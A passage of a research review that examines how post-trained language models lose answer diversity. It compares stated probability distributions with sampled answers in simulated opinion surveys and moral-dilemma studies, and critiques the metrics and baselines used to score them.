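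A bigger problem for this explanation is that OLMo-2's sampling error rose during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Jang and colleagues also note that Mistral's error more than doubled, even though its developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning alone.

Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the drop in diversity came before preference training. They had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 write poems, and measured how different the poems were from one another. The score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference training. About 70 percent of the total drop came during supervised fine-tuning.

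Raters could still influence the earlier stage indirectly, for example if developers choose typical replies as training examples. But a preference for typical text fits the evidence better as a contributing cause than as the main one.

### How a collapsed model can state a distribution

The same paper gives a formal argument for why asking for a distribution gets around the collapse. Suppose a model has collapsed completely, so that each prompt always produces the reply the base model considers most likely. The result then depends on what kind of reply the prompt asks for:

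1. If the prompt asks for one answer, the model always gives the most typical answer.
2. If it asks for a list of different answers, the model always gives the same list. Picking from the list at random gives each answer an equal share.
3. If it asks for answers with probabilities, the model again gives a fixed reply, but an outside program can use those probabilities to draw answers in unequal shares.

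Zhang and colleagues call the third method *verbalized sampling*. Their prompts ask for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. For a survey question with fixed options, verbalized sampling is practically the same as asking for the distribution. Jang and colleagues found average distances of 0.23 and 0.22 for the two methods on their Pew questions, which weren't statistically significantly different.

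The proof shows that a fixed reply can contain the base model's distribution, because the researchers can choose the probabilities in it. Whether a real model writes accurate probabilities has to be tested. The second step also assumes that the list has no repeats, but a list of 20 answers with 14 As and 6 Bs can express a 70/30 split. GPT-4o's lists were as accurate as its stated probabilities.

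Nothing in the argument depends on why the model collapsed. The success of verbalized sampling is therefore not evidence that raters caused the problem.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 percent of the time when asked directly for a US state. When it instead stated a probability for naming each state, the probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. Zhang and colleagues take this match as a sign that stated probabilities can recover what a model learned before post-training.

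On opinion questions, a post-trained model's stated percentages seem to reflect more than the base model's own answers, because in the Pew test they were closer to people's answers than the base model's samples were for every pair except the 7B one. The distances were 0.185 for the stated percentages and 0.274 for the samples in the 32B pair, and 0.213 and 0.263 for Qwen3-14B. The larger models may be drawing on written reports about public opinion, which could help them estimate a percentage more than they help them imitate one participant.

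### One character or a loss of entropy?

Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss a different explanation, based on a theory, the Persona Selection Model. A base model can continue text by many kinds of people. Post-training steers it toward a single character, the helpful assistant. When a prompt asks for a Democrat's answer, the model produces the assistant's impression of a Democrat, which varies less than real Democrats do. When the prompt asks for percentages, the assistant treats the question as factual and does its best to answer it.

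This would explain why post-trained models state percentages well and exaggerate the differences between groups. It also doesn't require preference training, because the example replies in supervised fine-tuning could teach a model the assistant's character.

But a loss of entropy alone explains much of the same evidence. As in the tax example, concentrating each group's answers on its top answer exaggerates the difference between groups with different majorities. The collapse also appears when a model has to choose between two letters with stated odds, where there is no person to imitate. The character theory could also cover this case, since an assistant may treat every question as having one right answer, but it would then predict almost the same behavior as a loss of entropy.

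A loss of entropy mostly describes what happens, though, and still needs a cause. Hu and colleagues point to the training objectives. Pretraining penalizes a base model for giving a low probability to anything people write, so the model has to cover the full variety. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for concentrating on replies that score well. This explanation fits the later stages but not supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses the same objective as pretraining and differs mainly in its data.

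The type of data may therefore matter more at that stage. Instruction datasets often contain only one good reply per prompt, so a model learns little from them about how replies should vary. Results from Centaur, a model trained on the choices of many participants in psychology experiments, offer some support for this. On *SimBench*, Centaur improved on its Llama base model and kept the base model's strength on contested questions, although ordinary instruction tuning produced a higher overall score (16.56, compared with 8.54 for Centaur).

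Grief-Albert and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations. They suggest finding the stage at which simulated people lose their variety, and checking whether answers for different groups pass through shared representations inside the network. Comparing the base and post-trained models' answers could also help. If post-training only reduces entropy, each simulated group should move toward the answer that was already most probable for it in the base model. If post-trained models instead give a more stereotyped answer than that one, a loss of entropy can't be the whole explanation.

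## When the stated favourite is not the answer the model gives

If a model's option probabilities were only a sharper version of the percentages it states, the same answer would come first in both. Measuring the distance between the two doesn't show whether it does. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the single destinations that Llama 3.3 70B named for flights from Indianapolis with the percentages it wrote for a range of airports. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1. A divergence that large is possible even if the model always names its stated favourite.

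Liu and colleagues asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and also to state the percentage of respondents who would choose each answer. Averaged over the three models, the top answers from the two methods differed on 37 percent of questions. With no country in the prompt, they differed on 38 percent.

This mismatch matters for simulated surveys, where researchers often see only the model's top answer. When Jang and colleagues repeated persona prompts, most personas produced the same answer on more than 90 percent of runs. The answer to which the model assigns the highest percentage may therefore almost never appear in the simulation.

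| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same top answer | 64.9% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Closeness to people's top answer, option probabilities | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.748 |
| Closeness to people's top answer, stated | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.765 |
| Match with the human split, option probabilities | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Match with the human split, stated | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.843 |

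Closeness is 1 when the model's top answer is also people's top answer, and falls in equal steps to 0 at the opposite end of the scale. It averages 0.787 for the option probabilities and 0.788 for the stated percentages, so neither predicts people's top answer better. The last two rows use the survey score of Santurkar and colleagues, which compares whole distributions, and the stated percentages do clearly better on it. Their advantage therefore comes from their shape, since they are only somewhat flatter than the distribution of people's answers, while the option probabilities are far too concentrated.

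### Why the favourites differ

Some of the mismatches may be near-ties. In a Pew question that Meister and colleagues use as an example, 54.8 percent of respondents said belief in God is important for being considered a good and moral person. An estimate of 48 percent would be off by less than 7 points but would still have the wrong favourite. Liu and colleagues count every mismatch equally, however narrow the lead. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, includes a measure of top-answer agreement that accounts for ties. A similar measure would help separate near-ties from real reversals.

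The order of the options could also be responsible. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. All the models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' probabilities were almost even on every question. This is what would happen if a model responded only to the label, because each answer is labelled A in some of the orders. Those models are old, but the procedure Liu and colleagues describe doesn't shuffle the options either, so some of their top answers may reflect a label rather than an opinion.

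The two prompts also ask for different things. Suppose 40 percent of a country strongly agrees with a statement, 35 percent agrees and 25 percent disagrees. The most common answer is "strongly agree", but the median respondent's answer is "agree". A model could reasonably answer "agree" for a typical respondent and still state all three percentages correctly. The study would count this as a mismatch, although the model has made no mistake.

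The wording matters even among prompts that ask for a single answer. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. One prompt told the model to answer as a person from a given country, and another told it to predict how such a person would answer. GPT-5.4's answers were on average 0.313 away from the human split when it played the person and 0.270 when it predicted. Prediction came closer in all 13 combinations of country and language. The improvement was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with both prompts. Part of the 37 percent may therefore come from asking the model to play a role in one prompt and make a prediction in the other.

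### How a flat guess earns a good score

The shape of a model's stated percentages can also give it a better score than it deserves. The clearest case is the ranking in which OLMo's stated percentages matched Mongolia second best of 66 countries and regions. In an earlier paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the same researchers (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1's stated percentages matched Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well. They suggested that the model might have learned about these countries indirectly, for instance from regional media. But the average of all countries' answers matched Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did, which makes special knowledge of the country an unlikely explanation.

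A small example shows how a high score can arise without any knowledge. Suppose people in one country divide 30/25/25/20 over four ordered answers, and people in another divide 70/20/7/3. A program writes 25/25/25/25 for both. For the first country, the cumulative shares are off by 0.05 at each of the three steps, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 and the score is

$$1-\frac{0.15}{3}=0.95$$

For the second country, the program scores only 0.64. A forecaster who knows something about that country and writes 55/25/12/8 scores 0.90, which is still below the program's score for the first country, achieved without any information.

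Mongolian answers are split nearly evenly, like those of the first country. Liu and colleagues (2026) report the score a flat guess would get, so one can calculate how much of the gap between that score and a perfect one OLMo closes.

| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat guess | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| OLMo's stated percentages | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Share of the remaining distance covered | 18% | 46% | 7% |

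OLMo appears to match Mongolia and the United States equally well on the raw score, but it improves on the flat guess much more for the United States. Llama and Qwen show the same contrast, with improvements of 9 and 12 percent for Mongolia and about 53 percent for the United States. Mongolia ranked second for OLMo but between 8th and 26th for the other five models in the study.

The prompts named no country, and OLMo stated a single set of percentages for each question, which the researchers compared with the answers from all 66 countries and regions. This ranking therefore shows whose answers resemble that one generic estimate, and it couldn't have measured how well OLMo can estimate Mongolians' answers.

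Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already found this problem in option probabilities, on American surveys as well as the World Values Survey. The more evenly a group's answers were divided, the better the models seemed to represent it. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to poorer Americans, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. These groups had the most evenly divided answers within the categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly divided answers in their categories. So at least some claims about whose opinions a model reflects may instead describe which groups are divided.

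### Two checks

The simplest check is to score a flat guess on the same questions. *SimBench*, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, builds this comparison into its score:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the human split, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every option the same share. If people split evenly on a question, the denominator is 0, so in practice the researchers divide by its average over the whole dataset. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 40 percent lower than that of $U$. Ten models scored below 0, which means they did worse than $U$. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date, but readers could still easily overlook a negative score in a study that reports only raw distances.

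The other check is whether a model's predictions rise and fall with the human answers from one question to the next. A program that gives the same answer to every question can't pass it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions with answers people gave in 2026, after OpenAI released the model. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual average answers was 0.71. Two simple baselines used answers from 2025. Copying the answer to the most similarly worded earlier question gave a correlation of 0.22, and averaging the answers to earlier questions from the same part of the survey gave 0.19.

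GPT-4.1 must have used more than a flat guess to get 0.71, though the margin over the baselines is less impressive than it looks. The matching was crude. It paired four questions about how often people travel with one about religious attendance. Researchers also need to report a distance, as with the variance correlation.

### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues' own remedy is to combine the two measures into one distribution:

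$$D = w \times \text{option probabilities} + (1-w)\times\text{stated shares}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture is meant to keep the shape of the stated shares while putting the model's own top answer first. In an illustration from the paper, a model's stated shares for how important family is in people's lives are 40/35/15/10, but its option probabilities are 21/65/10/4. The stated favourite is "very important", while the model's own answer would be "rather important". With a weight of 0.3, the mixture is about 34/44/14/8, so "rather important" leads and the other answers keep sizeable shares. Any weight above about 0.10 would change the order here.

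To choose the weight, the researchers minimize

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,V)+\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \max_{k\neq t}D_k-D_t\right)$$

where $V$ is the stated shares and $t$ is the answer with the highest option probability. The first term keeps the mixture close to the stated shares. The second is a penalty for every point by which some other answer leads $t$, and it disappears once $t$ is in front. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty more important. Human answers come in only when the researchers choose $\lambda$. Each model has one weight per dataset, so a stated favourite with a very large lead can stay in first place.

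The paper tests the mixture on six models with persona prompts, using the three datasets from Meister and colleagues' survey experiments. The table gives the averages. The distance for option probabilities alone is derived from the paper's combined scores, which are agreement minus distance.

| | Agreement with the model's own top answer | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|
| Stated shares | 71.6% | 28.8% |
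| Mixture | 95.6% | 33.8% |
| Option probabilities | 100% | 50.7% |

The stated shares are still the best of the three for estimating how people would answer. The mixture is 5 points less accurate, but it is useful to someone who runs a simulation at a temperature near 0 and wants a distribution that ranks the simulation's usual answer first while keeping the minority answers. Rescaling the temperature can't do this, because it never changes which answer ranks first.

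A simpler rule might also work. Whenever the stated favourite differs from the model's own answer, a researcher could swap their stated shares so that the model's answer gets the larger one. This would guarantee 100 percent agreement. Liu and colleagues don't test this rule, so it's unclear how much the fitted weights add beyond it.

The mixture's spread was very close to the human one: its normalized entropy was 0.73, against 0.75 for people and 0.85 for the stated shares. This match is less impressive than it looks, because blending a distribution that is too flat with one that is too sharp produces a spread between the two. The mixture was also still further from the human split than the stated shares were.

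Liu and colleagues also applied the mixture to the country ranking, and Mongolia fell from second place to tenth in OLMo's ranking. They interpret the fall as correcting an artifact, but adding a sharp distribution will usually lower the match with an evenly divided country, whether or not the model had learned anything about that country. Averaged over the six models, Mongolia's score fell from 0.882 to 0.848, which is below the flat guess's score.

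As an outside test, they checked whether a model scored higher for countries where it was also more accurate about everyday life. The mixture did better than the stated shares in 10 of 12 tests. This is weak evidence because it covers only 11 countries, and the option probabilities alone also did better than the stated shares in nine tests.

The model was asked how a group would answer, never for its own view, so a blend of the option probabilities (which the paper calls "behavior") and the stated shares (which it calls "knowledge") doesn't measure what the model believes. The weight also depends on the dataset and on how much the researcher cares about agreement. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the option probabilities got a weight of 0.89 on the American opinion questions and 0.37 on the books. A different $\lambda$ would produce a different mixture from the same model and the same two outputs.

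## Repeated moral verdicts compared with human votes

Most of the experiments described so far asked a model to answer for other people or to estimate their answers. When a prompt asks for the model's own moral verdict, a mismatch with the human split is not in itself an error. Researchers still compare repeated verdicts with human votes, partly because people now ask models for moral advice, and a model that always returns the same verdict gives them no sign that others would disagree.

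### Verdicts on Reddit stories

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They kept the individual judgments of commenters who either blamed or cleared the poster, which gave them 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 judgments each.

Models have probably seen many such posts in training. To make recall less likely, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's jargon, and kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that it never recognized as coming from the forum. As a result, the models judged a short neutral summary, while the commenters had judged the poster's own account.

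The prompt told the model to act as an "impartial moral evaluator", call the main person's behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and explain why. The researchers ran it once for each human judgment of a story. They took the difference between the model's and the humans' shares of "acceptable" verdicts, which is the total variation distance when there are two answers. The table gives the averages.

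| Model or method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| "Sampled" | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| "Inferred" | 0.33 | 0.27 |
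| "Model Council" | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The paper doesn't report how a fixed 50/50 guess would score, but we can estimate it. The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size by the majority's share of the vote, from 50 to 60 percent up to 90 to 100 percent. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each group, a 50/50 guess would be off by 0.25 on average, and so would a program that always gave the majority's verdict. Only o1, o3-mini and the council did better, by a small margin.

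The models came closest to the human votes where commenters nearly all agreed. In the most contested group, the GPT models were off by about 0.34 and the council by about 0.30, while a 50/50 guess would be off by only 0.05. Russo and colleagues conclude that alignment worsens as human disagreement increases. But any model that gives firm verdicts and usually sides with the majority would produce this pattern, because a constant answer on the majority's side is close to a near-unanimous vote and far from an even one.

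The GPT models sometimes gave both verdicts on the same dilemma, though. A model that returned a single verdict on every call would be off by at least 0.40 on every dilemma in the most contested group, and the GPT models scored 0.34. On average, their answers were about as lopsided as an 85/15 split.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which increases this variation, reduced every model's distance from the human vote by 0.03 to 0.12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved most, probably because it had the most to correct. If its verdicts were constant at temperature 0, its average distance of 0.41 means that it sided with the minority on at least 16 percent of the dilemmas. On those dilemmas, an occasional different verdict brings the model closer to the vote, whether or not the dilemma is contested.

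The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than the commenters did. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common accounted for 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of the commenters'. Autonomy made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the commenters'.

### Personas, a council and sampled values

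The three methods at the bottom of the table don't ask a model what share of people would call the behaviour acceptable, though they might look like estimates of the vote.

"Inferred" and "Sampled" are persona prompts. One gave the model an age and gender on each call, drawn from what Reddit users had disclosed about themselves. The other gave it scores for age, gender and political leaning, which the researchers had inferred from the forums where each commenter posted. Both did slightly worse than the GPT models without personas. An appendix labels the prompt with the inferred scores "Sampled", so it isn't certain which result belongs to which prompt.

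The "Model Council" pools verdicts from different models. If seven out of ten models always call an act acceptable and three always call it unacceptable, the council returns a 70/30 split. The spread in the council's verdicts comes at least partly from differences between models, so it can't show that any one model's answers vary.

The study therefore has no verbalized distribution, and it can't test whether stated percentages come closer to human votes on moral questions.

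Russo and colleagues made the verdicts vary much more by giving the model a different set of weights for the 60 values on each call, drawn from the values that commenters had mentioned in stories on the same topic. The average distance fell from the council's 0.22 to 0.08, and in the most contested dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. A 50/50 guess would do as well on the contested dilemmas but much worse overall, so the method must have kept the verdicts nearly unanimous where people agreed. However, it needs a large collection of human explanations, and each call tells the model how to weigh the values. The spread therefore shows how the model's verdict depends on those weights, not how split its verdicts are without them.

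### Do varying verdicts change when the story is reworded?

A model verdict that varies between identical calls might also change easily when someone retells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 newer posts from the same forum. The models could choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

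For 200 of the stories, they repeated the original prompt 15 times at a temperature of 0.4 and calculated the normalized entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 if all 15 agree and 1 if they split evenly among the five options. A 10-to-5 split between two verdicts gives about 0.4. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, about what it would get if one story in nine split 10 to 5 and the rest were unanimous. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, about what it would get if two stories in five split that way.

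The low temperature makes the models look more consistent than they would at the usual setting. A model that splits 80/20 between two verdicts at a temperature of 1 would split about 97/3 at 0.4.

The researchers then made 11 altered versions of every story. Some had trivial edits, such as a different time of day or one sentence fewer. Others changed the point of view, and the rest added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". On a smaller sample, they changed only the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to the system message, the part of a prompt where developers usually put them. The table shows how often verdicts changed. "Repeats differ" is the share of stories for which three identical calls didn't all return the same verdict.

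| Model | Mean entropy | Repeats differ | Trivial edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |

Verdicts changed more often for stories with higher entropy, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. The figures here are lower because they come from a stricter test, in which the researchers used one run as the reference verdict and calculated entropy only from the other 14. In their statistical model, stories with an entropy near 0.05 had a 15 to 25 percent chance of a changed verdict, compared with 35 to 55 percent at an entropy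 of 0.4.

Part of this link would appear even if rewording had no effect. When a model divides 10 to 5 between two verdicts on the original story, any two of its replies have a 44 percent chance of differing, which is already within the range predicted for an entropy of 0.4. Separating the runs keeps the reference verdict out of the entropy calculation but doesn't remove this effect. At an entropy of 0.05, chance differences would account for only about 3 percentage points of the 15 to 25 percent. Rewording must therefore change many verdicts that look settled when the same prompt is repeated.

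High entropy is therefore good evidence that a verdict is unstable, but low entropy is only weak evidence that it is stable. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when given the same prompt repeatedly, yet it changed 39 percent of its verdicts when the researchers moved the instructions, more than any other model. As with the personas that Jang and colleagues tested, repeating a single prompt can make an answer look more stable than it is.

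The rates in the last two columns aren't directly comparable with the others. The smaller sample contained equal numbers of stories with each of the four main verdicts, so GPT-4.1 had initially blamed everyone or no one in half of them. Those two verdicts changed most often in the main test, at 50.6 and 54.0 percent, compared with 8.9 percent when the model blamed the other party. The point-of-view test also changed the prompts as well as the story, replacing the forum's labels with more neutral ones.

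### Why spread isn't the same as indecision

The spread of a model's verdicts does not reliably show how undecided it is. A model that always answers 4, the middle of a seven-point scale, has no spread but may be completely undecided. If a model answers 1 on half of its calls and 7 on the other half, its spread is large, though no single answer expresses any doubt. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) goes some way toward treating varied verdicts as indecision. It uses a model's probabilities over a seven-point scale as its "belief state" on a moral dilemma and measures how they shift when other people's opinions enter the conversation.

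With categories instead of a scale, verdicts can vary because the categories overlap. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort models' free-form advice into the five verdicts, and the two agreed only about two thirds of the time. They often disagreed about whether the advice blamed the narrator alone or everyone. Because these verdicts overlap, a model could alternate between them without any change in its judgment. When the researchers repeated the original prompts, 55 percent of the 78 verdict changes they counted did not affect whether the narrator was at fault.

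A verdict that changes after rewording is no easier to interpret. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, since caffeine often makes her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. The original verdict may have been so close that any small change would have flipped it. But a judge with settled standards might also change the verdict, because the new sentence makes the man sound less willing to consider her side.

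The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a model may give the same answer on every call even when its preference is slight, as happened in the experiments with stated odds. To learn whether a model is undecided, researchers have to give it a way to express indecision.

### A coin-flip option

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models' repeated answers with human votes on which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differ in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis, or in how many children depend on them. In 14 such scenarios from an earlier study of people, an average of 17.3 percent of participants chose against the majority. The researchers ran nine models through the series 60 times each at a temperature of 1. For the eight models whose totals the paper gives, between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of answers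 went against the model's own usual choice.

Raising the temperature hardly changed this. At a temperature of 2, Llama 3.3 70B still chose the same patient in all ten runs of every scenario. In two scenarios, however, six models consistently chose one patient at temperatures 0 and 2 but mostly or always chose the other at 1. Temperature can't reverse a preference and then restore it, so a difference between the prompts or a mix-up in the patients' labels is a more likely explanation.

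The models agreed with the human majority when one patient was better on every attribute, but in several scenarios that had divided people, most models preferred the patient that most people had not chosen. For instance, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time on the waiting list.

The researchers repeated the 14 scenarios with a third option, to flip a coin. People chose it in most of the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than any other model, but still much less often than people did. The researchers also tried four other wordings of the third option: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the patients are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording affected some models, particularly Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no version made undecided answers common.

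Someone who chooses the coin may be certain that a lottery is the fairest way to treat two similar patients, so the choice isn't a perfect sign of indecision. The other wordings partly address this, because someone can choose "the patients are too similar" without endorsing a lottery. Each conversation also included the model's earlier choices, which may have encouraged it to keep choosing decisively. Without that history, three models chose the coin somewhat more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in every run of two scenarios in which the patients differed only in how much they drank.

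Those two scenarios show why indecision and spread need separate measures. In every sample, Gemini answered that it wouldn't choose between the patients, so its answers showed indecision but no spread.

Some critics object that comparing one model with many people is unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model in use often answers many queries, so it matters whether its answers vary as a population's would. This is a good reason to measure the difference, but it doesn't tell us whether the model is less decided than a person. It would be better to compare the model with one person who faces the same choice several times. The scenarios that divided people come from a study of how stable moral preferences are, in which 150 people answered over multiple sessions. The researchers pooled these answers, so their results don't show how often individuals changed their minds.

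The study also fine-tuned four open models to see whether training could make them express indecision. The models were trained on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested on ten further decisions per person. None of them had used the coin before training, but all of them did afterwards. More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

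These error rates are not as bad as they seem, because the scenario description didn't identify the person, and people differ in when they hesitate. If people chose at random to flip the coin in a quarter of their decisions, a model that flipped equally often would be wrong in three quarters of its own flips and would miss three quarters of theirs. The training taught the models to use the option, but the results don't establish that they learned which choices people find hard.

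Requiring a verdict may hide some hesitation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a Reddit story with no instructions, a second model classified 21 percent of replies as containing no verdict, compared with at most 2 percent when the prompt asked for one. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier chose "no verdict" about twice as often as human raters did on a validation sample. A reply that offers only advice may also reflect tact or caution about judging the user rather than uncertainty about who was wrong.

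### The missing comparison

None of these studies asked models to state how people split on the dilemmas the models judged. A brief search found no study that compares a model's statement of how people split on moral questions with its own repeated verdicts, though one may exist. Some of the survey experiments included moral questions, such as whether drinking alcohol is acceptable, but Meister and colleagues told the models to answer as members of a group.

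Several studies nearly make this comparison but lack a necessary part. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks separately what is right, what people would do and what the model would do, but takes only one deterministic reply per prompt, so it has no sampled frequencies. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) sampled 100 answers to each version of its questions about whom a robot should help first, but its human benchmark ranks countries by strength of preference and doesn't give the share of people who would choose each option. For example, a country with a score of 0 still prefers to help the larger group, but less strongly than the other countries do.

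The 1,618 Reddit dilemmas already have human votes and repeated model verdicts. To complete the comparison, researchers would only need to ask each model what percentage of the forum's commenters would call the behaviour acceptable. They should use the same retellings, report the results for each level of agreement, and check whether the stated percentages rise and fall with the votes across dilemmas. A model that guessed the same percentage every time would fail this check.

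## Asking separately for the model's view, its estimate of others and its prediction of itself

Researchers can ask a model what is right in a moral dilemma, what people do, or what the model itself would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* uses the same scenarios for all three questions. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity. In the mildest fraud, the offender adds $20 to a travel expense, and in the most serious, the offender adds $20,000 to a department's travel budget.

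The three questions are "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" and "Do you report it in that situation?" Counting variations in wording, each question had 432 prompts. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered yes or no and gave a reason.

On average, the models answered yes more than 90 percent of the time when asked what is right or what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. They said yes more often when the crime was serious and less often when the relationship was close, and these differences were largest in their answers about what people do. For example, when a best friend breaks into a house and takes valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right but that people don't do it out of loyalty.

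These figures are shares of scenarios, not shares of people. A model that estimated that 60 percent of witnesses would report each crime could answer yes to all 432 prompts about people. The study therefore does not provide a verbalized distribution of people's responses.

The models' own decisions may also look more uniform than they were. About 18 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's replies to "Do you report it?" were unusable, compared with less than 1 percent for the other two questions. The paper mostly attributes unusable replies to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions about equally. Some of the missing replies may have been refusals, or objections that a language model can't witness a crime.

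A smaller test on four post-trained versions of OLMo gave a less clear result. One version answered that reporting was right in 84 percent of scenarios, that people do it in 11 percent, and that it would do it itself in 53 percent, almost midway between the other two figures.

### What people do and what people judge right

The paper calls the gap between the models' decisions and their predictions of human behavior an inconsistency. But someone can believe it's right to report a brother's crime, expect most people to stay silent, and still intend to report him.

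People can also split both on whether an act is wrong and on whether they would do it themselves. Sixty percent might say it is wrong for the woman to keep quiet about the affair, and 60 percent might keep quiet in her place. If a model correctly estimates how many people would keep quiet, comparing its estimate with the share who call it wrong would make the model look wrong by any difference between the two shares.

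The problem with the paper's check against human annotators is that it compares answers to different questions. Four people judged whether the crime *should* be reported in 80 of the scenarios, but the models' answers were about what people *do*. The rank correlation averaged 0.94. The average error was 0.254 in the paper's results table but 0.227 in its text. Errors ranged from 0.155 for o3-mini to 0.389 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

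Both sets of answers would rise with the severity of the crime and fall with closeness to the offender, which is enough to produce a high rank correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the models predict behavior accurately, and the paper acknowledges that it has no human data to test this.

### The false consensus effect in people

A model's estimate of other people's answers may depend on its own answer, even if a researcher asks for the two separately. People's estimates usually depend on their own answers too. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House showed this in 1977 with 320 participants, who each read one of four stories. In one story, a supermarket has filmed a shopper, who must decide whether to let it use the footage in a commercial. Participants chose what they would do and estimated how many others would do the same.

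*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports that, averaged over the stories, people who chose the first option estimated that 65.7 percent of others would choose it. People who chose the second option estimated that 48.5 percent would choose the first. This 17-point difference is the *false consensus effect*. It only compares the two groups' estimates, so it doesn't show by itself which group is wrong.

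Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the supermarket story to 7,205 people. Those who would sign the release estimated that 69 percent of others would too, while those who would refuse estimated that 43 percent would sign. Overall, 54 percent chose to sign, so both groups overestimated their own side, the signers by about 15 points and the refusers by about 11.

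### Testing models for the same effect

Park and colleagues gave two of the stories to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1. They couldn't test the supermarket story, because 99.7 percent of the model's answers were to sign, which left almost no refusals to compare them with.

The other story is about a driver with a speeding ticket who can pay the fine or contest it in court. The model's estimate of the share of others who would pay was 73.1 percent in runs where it chose to pay and 58.7 percent in runs where it chose to go to court. The difference was 14 points, compared with 24 points for people in Many Labs 2.

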